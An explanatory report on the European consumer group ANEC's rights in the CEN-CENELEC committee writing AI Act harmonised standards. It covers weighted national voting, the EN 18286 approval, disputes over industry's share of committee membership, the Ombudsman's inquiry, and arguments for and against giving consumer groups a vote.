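# ANEC and voting rights for consumer groups in European AI Act standardisation

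## How European AI standards are written and who votes on them

ANEC, the European Association for the Coordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation, represents consumers in the bodies that write Europe's technical standards. One of those bodies is the committee drafting standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Companies can use these standards to show that they comply with the Act. ANEC can send experts to the committee, comment on drafts and file a formal opinion on them, but only national standards bodies can vote. ANEC and its sister organisation BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, want consumers to have a stronger role, though what they ask for differs from paper to paper.

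### ANEC and BEUC

ANEC's members are individuals. The national consumer organisations in each country agree on a person to appoint, ANEC's director general, Stephen Russell, said in *ANEC*, an interview with KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. Seven working groups of experts set ANEC's positions. According to ANEC, the digital society group briefs the people who speak for it on AI.

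The EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) finance ANEC. The European Commission put ANEC's EU operating grant at an average of €1.37 million a year, which covers its work on all kinds of standards, from toys to household appliances. Foundations have funded some of its AI work. The Mercator Foundation funded a joint project with BEUC from 2022 to 2024, and the European AI & Society Fund funded a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which first met in April 2025.

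BEUC works on consumer policy in general, and the EU co-funds it. In standardisation, ANEC puts experts in the drafting groups, while BEUC backs ANEC's campaign to open the system to civil society. The two organisations share a Brussels address and often publish together.

### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people for credit. Articles 9 to 15 set out these duties in general terms, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For example, *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), a joint ANEC and BEUC paper from the months before the Act became law, notes that the text requires data to be examined for possible biases but does not define bias.

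The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Since 1985, EU legislators have set essential requirements, mostly for the safety of physical products, and left standards bodies to work out the technical means of meeting them.

Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which conforms to it meets the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company may prove compliance some other way, but ANEC and BEUC note that the standard is often the easiest and cheapest route, so firms have a strong incentive to take it. The presumption applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission put it in its request for the AI standards. A provider with a presumption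 on logging, for example, would still have to show that its training data meets the Act's requirements.

### National delegations

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that share a management centre in Brussels, to write the standards for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and national electrotechnical committees from 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21.

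JTC 21 follows the national delegation principle, under which experts take part and countries vote through their national standards bodies. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a country should send no more than three delegates to a committee meeting, and they must convey "a national point of view that takes account of all interests affected". Each country forms that view in a national mirror committee, which companies, researchers and consumer groups can join. The Commission, the EFTA secretariat and organisations with a formal liaison may attend JTC 21 as observers, without a vote.

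Consumers therefore already have a formal share in every national vote, but Russell says that consumer expertise is weak or missing in many national committees, with Germany, where DIN has a dedicated consumer council, as the main exception. He is not neutral on this point, since the EU recognises and funds ANEC because of this gap. It does so under Annex III of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012, the Standardisation Regulation, alongside three other "Annex III organisations": ECOS for the environment, the trade union confederation ETUC, and Small Business Standards (SBS).

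### From request to Official Journal

Only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, is known to have completed the whole process. It sets out the quality management system, meaning the internal procedures and controls, that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have.

The process starts with a standardisation request, which the Commission decides whether to issue after consulting the Annex III organisations. The Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, where each member has one delegate, then decides whether to accept it. The first AI request dates from May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one tied to the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by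 JTC 21's secretariat circulated as a Council of the EU document.

The national bodies appoint experts to the working groups that draft the standards, and these experts serve in a personal capacity. Organisations with observer status can also appoint experts, which gives ANEC its most direct access to the text. The Commission reported that ANEC had experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. SBS, itself an Annex III organisation, convenes Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. A working group refers problems it cannot settle to JTC 21, where the chair seeks consensus. If that fails, the national members can decide by majority vote. Neither the chair nor the secretary votes.

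The Commission has no vote either. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and, the Commission says, do no drafting. Still, in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a ready-made substitute for EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 has a different concept of risk from the Act. Unlike ANEC, which attends the same meetings, the Commission will later decide whether a standard gets legal effect, so drafters have good reason to listen to it.

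A finished draft goes out for public enquiry. The enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment, while JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations, including ANEC, could only comment. Members of the public can also comment through their national standards body.

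The working group then revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies normally vote on the revised draft in a second ballot, the formal vote. In October 2025 the Technical Board made an exception for late AI standards, allowing CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. The same package, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), included a request to JTC 21 to finalise drafts in small groups of experts who were already active. The shortcut matters a good deal to an organisation that can only comment at the enquiry, because a draft could be published with a flaw that the organisation had correctly pointed out.

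The national bodies seem not to have taken the shortcut with EN 18286. A catalogue record, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the standard at "closure of vote" in the formal approval stage on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June and says that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms that the standard was published by the end of July.

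A standard approved by the national bodies creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed whether it reflects the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this review as substantive. The Commission can hire outside consultants for it but chose to rely on its own AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. Officials use a checklist to confirm, among other things, that the standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. The Commission can withhold citation, but it maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content. If a standard fell short, the Commission would reconsider writing its own "common specifications", which the Act allows.

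The Commission also makes the last decision, whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

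### Counting the national votes

National votes are weighted at the enquiry and the formal vote. According to *How we work*, a guide from CEN/TC 278, the CEN committee on transport systems, the weights follow population, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. The Internal Regulations have separate tables of weights for CEN and CENELEC members.

Since July 2023, a second rule has allowed only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to decide on standards that the Commission has requested (Regulation (EU) 2022/2480). They decide whether to accept a request, start new work under it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. Standards bodies from the other five of the 34 countries (the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia) still vote, but they cannot carry or block a decision.

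CEN and CENELEC put this into practice by counting each ballot twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members only. If the two results differ, the Blue-type count prevails. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* does not define the term, but its stated purpose is to comply with the 2022 regulation, so the Blue-type members are presumably the EEA bodies.

A small ballot with an invented pass mark and weights shows the effect. Countries A, B and C are in the EEA and have weights of 10, 6 and 4. Countries D and E are outside it and have weights of 7 and 3. A draft needs 60% of the weight cast to pass.

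| Ballot | In favour | All members | EEA members only | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, D, E | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | Pending |
| Second | A, B | 16 of 30 (53%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Approved |

In the first ballot, the draft has a comfortable majority overall but fails among the EEA members. JTC 21 then has two weeks to discuss it, and it goes to the Technical Board within another two weeks. If the delegates there cannot agree, the Blue-type members alone decide by weighted vote. In the second ballot, the draft passes although it falls short of 60% among all members.

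An opinion from ANEC would not count towards any figure in the table, so it can matter only by changing how A or B votes. CEN and CENELEC could not give ANEC a deciding vote on AI Act standards just by rewriting their own regulations, because the EEA rule is EU law.

### The standards in December 2026

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard known to have been cited by December 2026. JTC 21 had published 18 documents in all by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Besides EN 18286, the main ones are technical reports, which are for information only, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

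The same sheet counts 35 documents under development. Among them, with "prEN" marking a draft, are most of the standards that the Commission asked for:

- risk management (prEN 18228)
- logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, in three parts)
- computer vision (prEN 18281)
- cybersecurity (prEN 18282)
- bias (prEN 18283)
- quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284)
- conformity assessment (prEN 18285)

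The sheet does not separate drafts in enquiry from drafts still with a working group, though some had probably reached enquiry by the summer. *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reported in June that Norway's standards body was urging businesses to respond to a consultation that summer, and that the country's technology sector had stayed quiet. The August 2026 deadline put pressure on all of this work, although the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through an amending regulation (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, hosted by the Future of Life Institute).

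Meanwhile, outsiders have trouble following the drafts because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participants. The EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, held an inquiry after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission wrote that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

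## Which rights ANEC has and which it asks for

ANEC has four of the six rights that affect how a standard is written. It can attend meetings and read drafts, comment on them, file a formal opinion, and appeal. It cannot chair a technical committee or vote. Since 2021 ANEC has asked for several stronger rights, including the right to chair, but it does not ask for a vote in CEN or CENELEC in its main statements on participation.

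### The six rights

| Right | What it allows | Does ANEC have it in CEN and CENELEC? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attending meetings and reading drafts | Yes, as an observer in committees and an expert in working groups |
| Comment | Proposing changes to the text | Yes, during drafting, at the enquiry and at the formal vote |
| Opinion | Filing a favourable or unfavourable view of a whole draft | Yes, since 2017 |
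| Appeal | Challenging a decision on a standard | Yes, apparently only for standards it worked on |
| Chair | Running a technical committee | No |
| Vote | Casting a ballot that counts towards the result | No |

CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, confirms that Annex III organisations can join any technical committee or working group "without restriction". They can also take part in the General Assemblies and the Technical Boards.

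ANEC has this access only at the European level. It has no guaranteed seat at ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, although ANEC and BEUC reported in January 2024 that more than 34% of CEN's catalogue and 74% of CENELEC's were identical copies of international standards. Copyright also prevents experts from circulating a working draft to outside groups for comment, so a consumer organisation that wants to read one has to join the standards work.

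To change a draft, ANEC has to comment on it or help write it. In a working group, its experts have the same rights as everyone else, so they can propose a sentence, argue for it and get it into the text without a vote. ANEC and BEUC give an example in which ANEC led a revision of the EN 60335 standards on household appliances so that they would cover safe use by children, older people and people with disabilities. This is ANEC's own account, but it suggests that an organisation without a vote can shape a standard. ANEC is in a weaker position when a dispute reaches the full committee, where only the national members vote.

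In a leaflet, ANEC (2017) described an appeal as a right to contest the ratification of a newly adopted standard. In *CEN and CENELEC's governance review in support of inclusiveness* (2022), ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS asked to extend this right to work they had not contributed to, which implies that the existing right is narrower. Because an appeal challenges a decision rather than the wording of a standard, a successful one could presumably stop or reopen the standard but would not add ANEC's preferred text.

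Chairing a committee would not give ANEC a vote, but it would give ANEC some influence over which objections get more time, because the chair has to seek consensus. ANEC can probably lead work in the working groups under a committee, as SBS, which has the same legal status, does in JTC 21's Working Group 2.

### How the right of opinion works

CEN and CENELEC gave ANEC, ECOS and ETUC the right of opinion on 1 January 2017. They extended it to SBS from 2 September 2024, according to their *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*.

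ANEC can file an opinion at the enquiry and again at the formal vote. Its secretariat fills in a template with ANEC's view of the draft, its part in the work and any comments it has already made, then uploads it to the online ballot platform. Every voter can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and CEN and CENELEC publish it with the results.

The committee then decides how to respond to ANEC's opinion. If the opinion at a formal vote is unfavourable, the committee must consider it at the first opportunity, usually its next meeting. According to ANEC's leaflet, if the national members adopt a standard despite such an opinion, the committee must advise the Technical Board, and should propose an action if it agrees with ANEC's reasons.

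CEN and CENELEC require an organisation that wants different wording to submit a comment in the usual way. They also encourage Annex III organisations to file opinions on work they took part in and to express them "in a sensitive and constructive way".

ANEC's opinion does not count in the ballot, so ANEC has to use it to persuade a national body while voting is open. ETUC, which presented part of the CEN and CENELEC slides, called the right to file an opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it rarely uses the right. The right may be weaker still for late AI standards. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, which they have allowed since October 2025, ANEC has one chance to file an opinion instead of two.

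### ANEC's requests since 2021

ANEC (2021) raised the issue in general terms in its July comments on the proposed AI Act. It called for "increased inclusiveness of the standardisation process" and wrote that "a reflection has to take place" about decision-making in the European standards organisations, mainly about "technical decisions and comments". ANEC did not say what the reflection should lead to.

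On 6 August 2021 ANEC replied to the Commission's plan for a standardisation strategy in its *Roadmap for the Standardisation Strategy* (2021). ANEC wrote that "we do not address the national delegation principle", because this lay more within the competence of the standards organisations as private bodies, but that its silence "should not be interpreted as meaning ANEC does not have a view". Later in the reply, it called it "extremely doubtful" that national delegation would ever deliver a sufficient consumer voice. ANEC wanted the EU to keep supporting the Annex III organisations as a complement to the national bodies, and member states to do more at home. It did not think the Standardisation Regulation needed revising.

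The requests became more specific in December 2022, after the Commission had called on the standards organisations to modernise their governance. Besides the wider right of appeal, ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS asked for "the right to hold a TC [technical committee] Secretariat or TC Chairpersonship". They also wanted an "Associate Membership", similar to a status ANEC and ECOS used to hold in CEN, to set them apart from other partner organisations.

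The four organisations did discuss voting in that paper, but only at the national level. They objected that many national standards bodies count one vote per participant, however many people that participant represents, and they wanted CEN and CENELEC to assess whether participation in national committees was balanced. They did not dispute that the national bodies hold the votes at the European level.

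In January 2024 ANEC and BEUC turned from the standards organisations' own rules to EU law. They proposed adding a list of rights for Annex III organisations to Article 5 of the Standardisation Regulation:

- entry to standardisation work without fees or obstacles
- copies of every draft at no charge
- "the ability to chair any technical body"
- a say on any proposal they choose to discuss
- a formal right of opinion like the one in CEN and CENELEC
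- appeals "at any stage" of a European standard's development
- appeals against adopting a standard written elsewhere
- consultation when the European Parliament or member states object to a harmonised standard

The list does not include a vote. ANEC and BEUC describe the weighted national vote and the EEA rule in the same paper, so the omission was probably deliberate.

They did ask for Annex III organisations to have a role after the vote, joining the Commission and the European standards organisations in assessing whether a draft harmonised standard complies with the Commission's request. The Commission would still make the final decision, but this role could be more useful to ANEC than a vote, because a standard that the Commission declines to cite gives companies no presumption of conformity.

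The clearest wording on votes is in *Annex III organisations comments on the CEN and CENELEC governance review* (February 2024), in which ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS again requested an "Associate membership", this time adding "(without voting rights)". They expected the title to help them at ISO and IEC, where people often do not know the term "Annex III organisation". They also asked for seats on the relevant standing committees. They objected to the Technical Boards' new "members only" sessions and wanted at least clear criteria for them.

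CEN and CENELEC met one of the 2022 requests by extending the right of opinion to SBS. They do not seem to have granted associate membership, since they still refer to "specific partnerships" in their January 2026 slides.

ANEC asked for less in its statements on the revision of the Regulation than in its 2024 list. In July 2025, ANEC (2025) asked that the law name the Annex III organisations as "designated beneficiaries", which would make their funding more secure. It also wanted the rules on effective participation to go beyond "a simple obligation of efforts" and take account of results. It did not repeat its requests for the chair or a wider right of appeal.

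CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, a 2026 newsletter item, again describes Annex III organisations as "complementing the national delegation principle". In an undated factsheet on the same revision, ANEC says that "inclusiveness must be non-negotiable" and asks for stable funding, national frameworks to support participation, more transparency about who takes part and better tools for remote work.

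ANEC did not explicitly request a vote in any of these statements, and in February 2024 it signed a request with ECOS, ETUC and SBS that expressly excluded one. It may have gone further elsewhere, but this evidence does not show that it campaigned for consumer votes. These papers do not identify anyone else who makes that demand either. ETUC complained in the January 2026 slides that it would need 34 experts, one for each CEN-CENELEC member, to work through the national votes, but it did not ask for its own vote in those slides.

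### What a vote would change

ANEC already votes in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, which companies and non-profit organisations can join directly. ANEC says in an undated count that it has "only a single vote" there, compared with 45 for the largest multinational companies. ANEC and BEUC point out that in ETSI, too, national organisations take the final decision on a European Standard by weighted vote, so ANEC has no vote at that stage.

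A vote in CEN could matter more, depending on its weight and how close the ballot was. In the earlier invented ballot, the three EEA countries A, B and C had weights of 10, 6 and 4, and the pass mark was 60%. Suppose EU law gave ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS a vote each, with a weight of 1, and all four voted the same way.

| Countries in favour | Countries only | With the four added votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
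| A and C | 14 of 20 (70%) | All against: 14 of 24 (58%) | Approval becomes rejection |
| A and B | 16 of 20 (80%) | All against: 16 of 24 (67%) | Still approved |
| A | 10 of 20 (50%) | All in favour: 14 of 24 (58%) | Still rejected |

With A and C in favour, the draft has 14 points, two more than the 12 it needs. The four organisations can defeat it only if they all vote against it. If one of them abstained, the draft would pass with 14 of 23 points (61%).

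With only A in favour, the draft is two points short, and four extra votes in favour are not enough to pass it. Each added vote raises the weight needed to pass by 0.6 points, so a vote against sets a draft back by 0.6 points, while a vote in favour gains it only 0.4. At any pass mark above half, extra votes do more to block a standard than to get one through.

The example overstates the influence of the four organisations. They hold a sixth of the total weight in it, but their share would probably be smaller in a real ballot among 30 EEA countries. They might also disagree with each other, as SBS represents small businesses that have to comply with the standards.

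Winning over one country can achieve more than the votes of all four organisations. With A and B in favour, the draft would pass even if all four organisations voted against it. But if B changed its vote after reading ANEC's opinion, support would fall to 10 of 20 and the draft would fail. ANEC made a similar point in its leaflet when it received the right of opinion in 2017, writing that it "needs to continue to lobby at the national level".

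### The proposed new Standardisation Regulation

The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. It would repeal the 2012 Regulation, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note to parliament. ANEC had said in 2025 that it preferred amendments over a full revision.

At a March 2026 hearing summarised by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, listed "improving participation of all stakeholders" among the Commission's objectives. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards organisations to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities.

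The present Article 5 requires European standards organisations only to "encourage and facilitate" such participation. If they had to ensure it, the law would be closer to the focus on results that ANEC asked for in 2025, although much would depend on how the law defined "effective" and who checked compliance. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, also lists new "transparency and inclusivity requirements".

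EUbusiness's account of the proposal does not mention votes or name the Annex III organisations, so it leaves unclear whether the proposal would name ANEC in the law or grant it any of the rights it lacks from the January 2024 list. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories. ANEC and BEUC had asked for free access to adopted harmonised standards, but such access would not help consumer groups outside the process influence a draft.

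Other parts of the proposal could leave ANEC with less influence. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. To do so, it would make more use of external technical specifications, accept interim documents as support for conformity and let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or specialised work. ANEC's rights to comment and file opinions apply under the CEN and CENELEC procedure, and it might not have them in another organisation. EUbusiness says conditions and safeguards would apply to external specifications. In its factsheet, ANEC asks that alternatives to full standards be used "only as a last resort, with full stakeholder involvement".

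At least one Annex III organisation wants changes to the proposal. The business groups SBS, SMEunited and EBC published their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) on 3 December, welcoming the proposal's objectives but calling for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the text, so the 2012 Regulation still governs ANEC's participation in JTC 21.

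## The argument for a stronger consumer role and the objections to it

ANEC does not ask for a vote in its main statements, but the complaints that it and other civil society groups make about standardisation could support one. The argument would rest on four premises:

1. Harmonised standards have legal force.
2. The AI standards settle questions of value as well as technical ones.
3. Industry dominates the bodies that write and approve the standards.
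4. Consumer groups have access to the work but too little influence for their participation to be effective.

The premise about legal force is the best supported, and the one about industry is the most disputed. Even if all four premises are true, they could justify something other than a vote, such as more funding for consumer experts.

### Legal force

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute between a builder and the supplier of crushed rock that had damaged a building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard that covered the rock. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it.

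In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

Neither ruling gives consumer groups a right to help write a standard, but the Court did give the Commission a duty to supervise the work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, cited the Court's phrase "detailed monitoring" in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

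In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not give the public access to drafts, agendas or minutes. Anjinho was less sure, noting in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

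The Commission is probably right about when a standard's legal effect begins, but this does little to weaken the case for consumer influence, because the drafters have settled the text by then. Similarly, people who will have to live with a law most need a say while it is still a bill in parliament.

### Value choices

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not define bias, and the common statistical definitions of it can conflict.

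Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and that 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. A system that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people. It is unbiased if bias means making more mistakes about one group than the other, but biased if bias means approving one group more often, and more data would not settle which definition to use. Under the second definition, the lender could correct the bias only by refusing some people who would repay or accepting some who would not.

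The drafters could avoid the choice by telling each provider to pick a definition and document it. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Leaving the definition to providers would also let companies decide what counts as fair in the systems they sell.

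Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output. For a credit-scoring system, a standard could treat a score and an error rate as sufficient, or it could also require the main factors behind each score. Requiring the factors would probably cost the developer more, but the bank could then share them with a customer it had turned down.

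JTC 21 has already had one dispute of this kind, over the meaning of "risk". An expert active in both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". According to the expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged it until the issue came up in JTC 21. This supports the claim that technical terms can hide value choices. But the Commission rejected the international standard on quality management partly because of its concept of risk, so the people worried about rights got the outcome they wanted on that standard without a consumer vote.

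In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue that violations of fundamental rights depend too much on context for a technical standard to certify compliance, and that courts have to decide. If they are right, some decisions about fundamental rights should not be made in JTC 21, regardless of who votes there.

### Who sits in JTC 21

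CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users described as members and found a few more through conference profiles and similar material, for a total of 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
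| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete (the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts) and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think that some kinds of expert were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. This is doubtful, because advertising a seat on the committee can win clients for a consultant but does little for a civil servant.

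JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness got a different result from a questionnaire it sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not report how many people replied or give a figure for each group, and the full results are on an internal platform.

Much of the difference could come from how each count classified consultants. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would put the same person under consultancies. Industry would lose its majority if all 29 people in the "others" row fell into the questionnaire's non-industry categories and at least seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent.

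Differences in response rate could have had a similar effect. If JTC 21 had 200 experts, 110 of them from industry, and 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others replied, then 54 of the 98 replies, or 55%, would come from outside industry, even though most of the experts were from industry. People who care about inclusiveness may well have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

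Industry's share of participants is probably around half. In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it added that civil society had more participants than in work on other safety laws. Even the questionnaire's result does not show that consumers are well represented, because it combines civil society with three other groups.

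The national committees decide how each country votes, so their membership matters more to the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the few that publish their members' names. In France, industry made up more than half of the AI committee and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the UK, two of 89 members came from civil society, although the UK's vote cannot decide whether an AI Act standard is adopted. These figures are better evidence of industry's influence than the LinkedIn count, but they cover only two of the 30 countries whose votes count towards that decision.

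Large companies can also join several national committees at once. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, described experts from one company backing each other's comments on behalf of different countries. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, though they have to present the position their national committee has agreed.

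### Access and influence

ANEC has experts in the working groups and co-chairs JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. ANEC's main difficulty is finding enough people and time. It has estimated that the AI standards alone require three full-time experts. In July 2025 ANEC wrote that even with outside funding it was "difficult (if not impossible)" to engage in JTC 21 as effectively as multinational companies.

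ANEC also wrote that its EU funding was about €400,000 lower in real terms in 2025 than in 2007, although its work had grown, and that it had raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017. The Commission, by contrast, reports that EU funding for the Annex III organisations as a group grew between 2015 and 2023 and covers most of their costs. Both accounts can be true because ANEC adjusts for inflation, starts from an earlier year and counts only its own funding.

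Other non-profit groups have trouble too. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Experts also typically pay their own travel and hotel costs.

Consumer groups may still have influence despite their limited resources. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the working groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights. Dornier was more cautious, saying that participation was higher than in other standards work but that its impact would become clear only after the votes. Outsiders cannot easily check this influence because they would have to compare ANEC's comments with successive drafts, which are confidential.

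*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argues that large corporations can dominate standard-setting because participation is non-binding and the Act's own consultative bodies, such as the Advisory Forum, can only advise. But nobody has a binding say in the working groups, where experts write most of the text, so the number of experts and the hours they can spend probably matter more there than formal rights.

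### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about the Commission's supervision of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission's summary of the complaint does not list voting rights for consumer groups among the demands.

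Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In a letter that January, the European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. One of Anjinho's questions was how this fitted with the duty of monitoring in *James Elliott*. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, because the letter also described the Commission's power to decide whether to endorse a standard. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the final drafts, but not to decide their technical content.

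The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule would exclude AI providers from JTC 21. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone. On publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

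Anjinho reached a decision on 25 November 2026, which the European Ombudsman announced two days later. According to the Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

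The Ombudsman's decision weakens the claim that nobody holds the standards bodies to account. It does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman assessed the Commission's conduct rather than that of CEN and CENELEC. If the standards bodies published experts' affiliations, outsiders could at least resolve the dispute over how many come from industry.

### From a stronger role to a vote

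There are at least six objections to giving consumer groups a vote. In its 2025 paper, ANEC responds to two of the concerns behind them, about industry's needs and national representation. The other replies below are not ANEC's.

**The Commission told the Ombudsman that standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users.** ANEC replies that a standard that meets society's needs as well as those of business can give European companies an advantage. A more direct reply is that giving consumer groups a vote would not remove any engineers from the working groups. Drafting a test for bias takes technical skill, but the people an AI system will score also have a stake in whether the test is good enough. The objection still has some force, because a voter who misunderstood a draft could help block a workable standard.

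**National bodies should already represent consumers.** ANEC replies that many do not represent them well enough, and that the Annex III organisations will still have to fill the gaps. The French and Dutch figures support this reply, but it does not justify giving ANEC a vote. German consumer groups, for instance, already have a share in Germany's vote through DIN, and a vote for ANEC would count their views a second time.

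**The Commission's observers have no vote.** The best reply to this objection is that the Commission does not need one, because it can refuse to cite the finished standard. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe hard and soft mechanisms through which the Commission can influence standards bodies. ANEC has no comparable power. The comparison does support ANEC and BEUC's 2024 request for a role in assessing finished standards.

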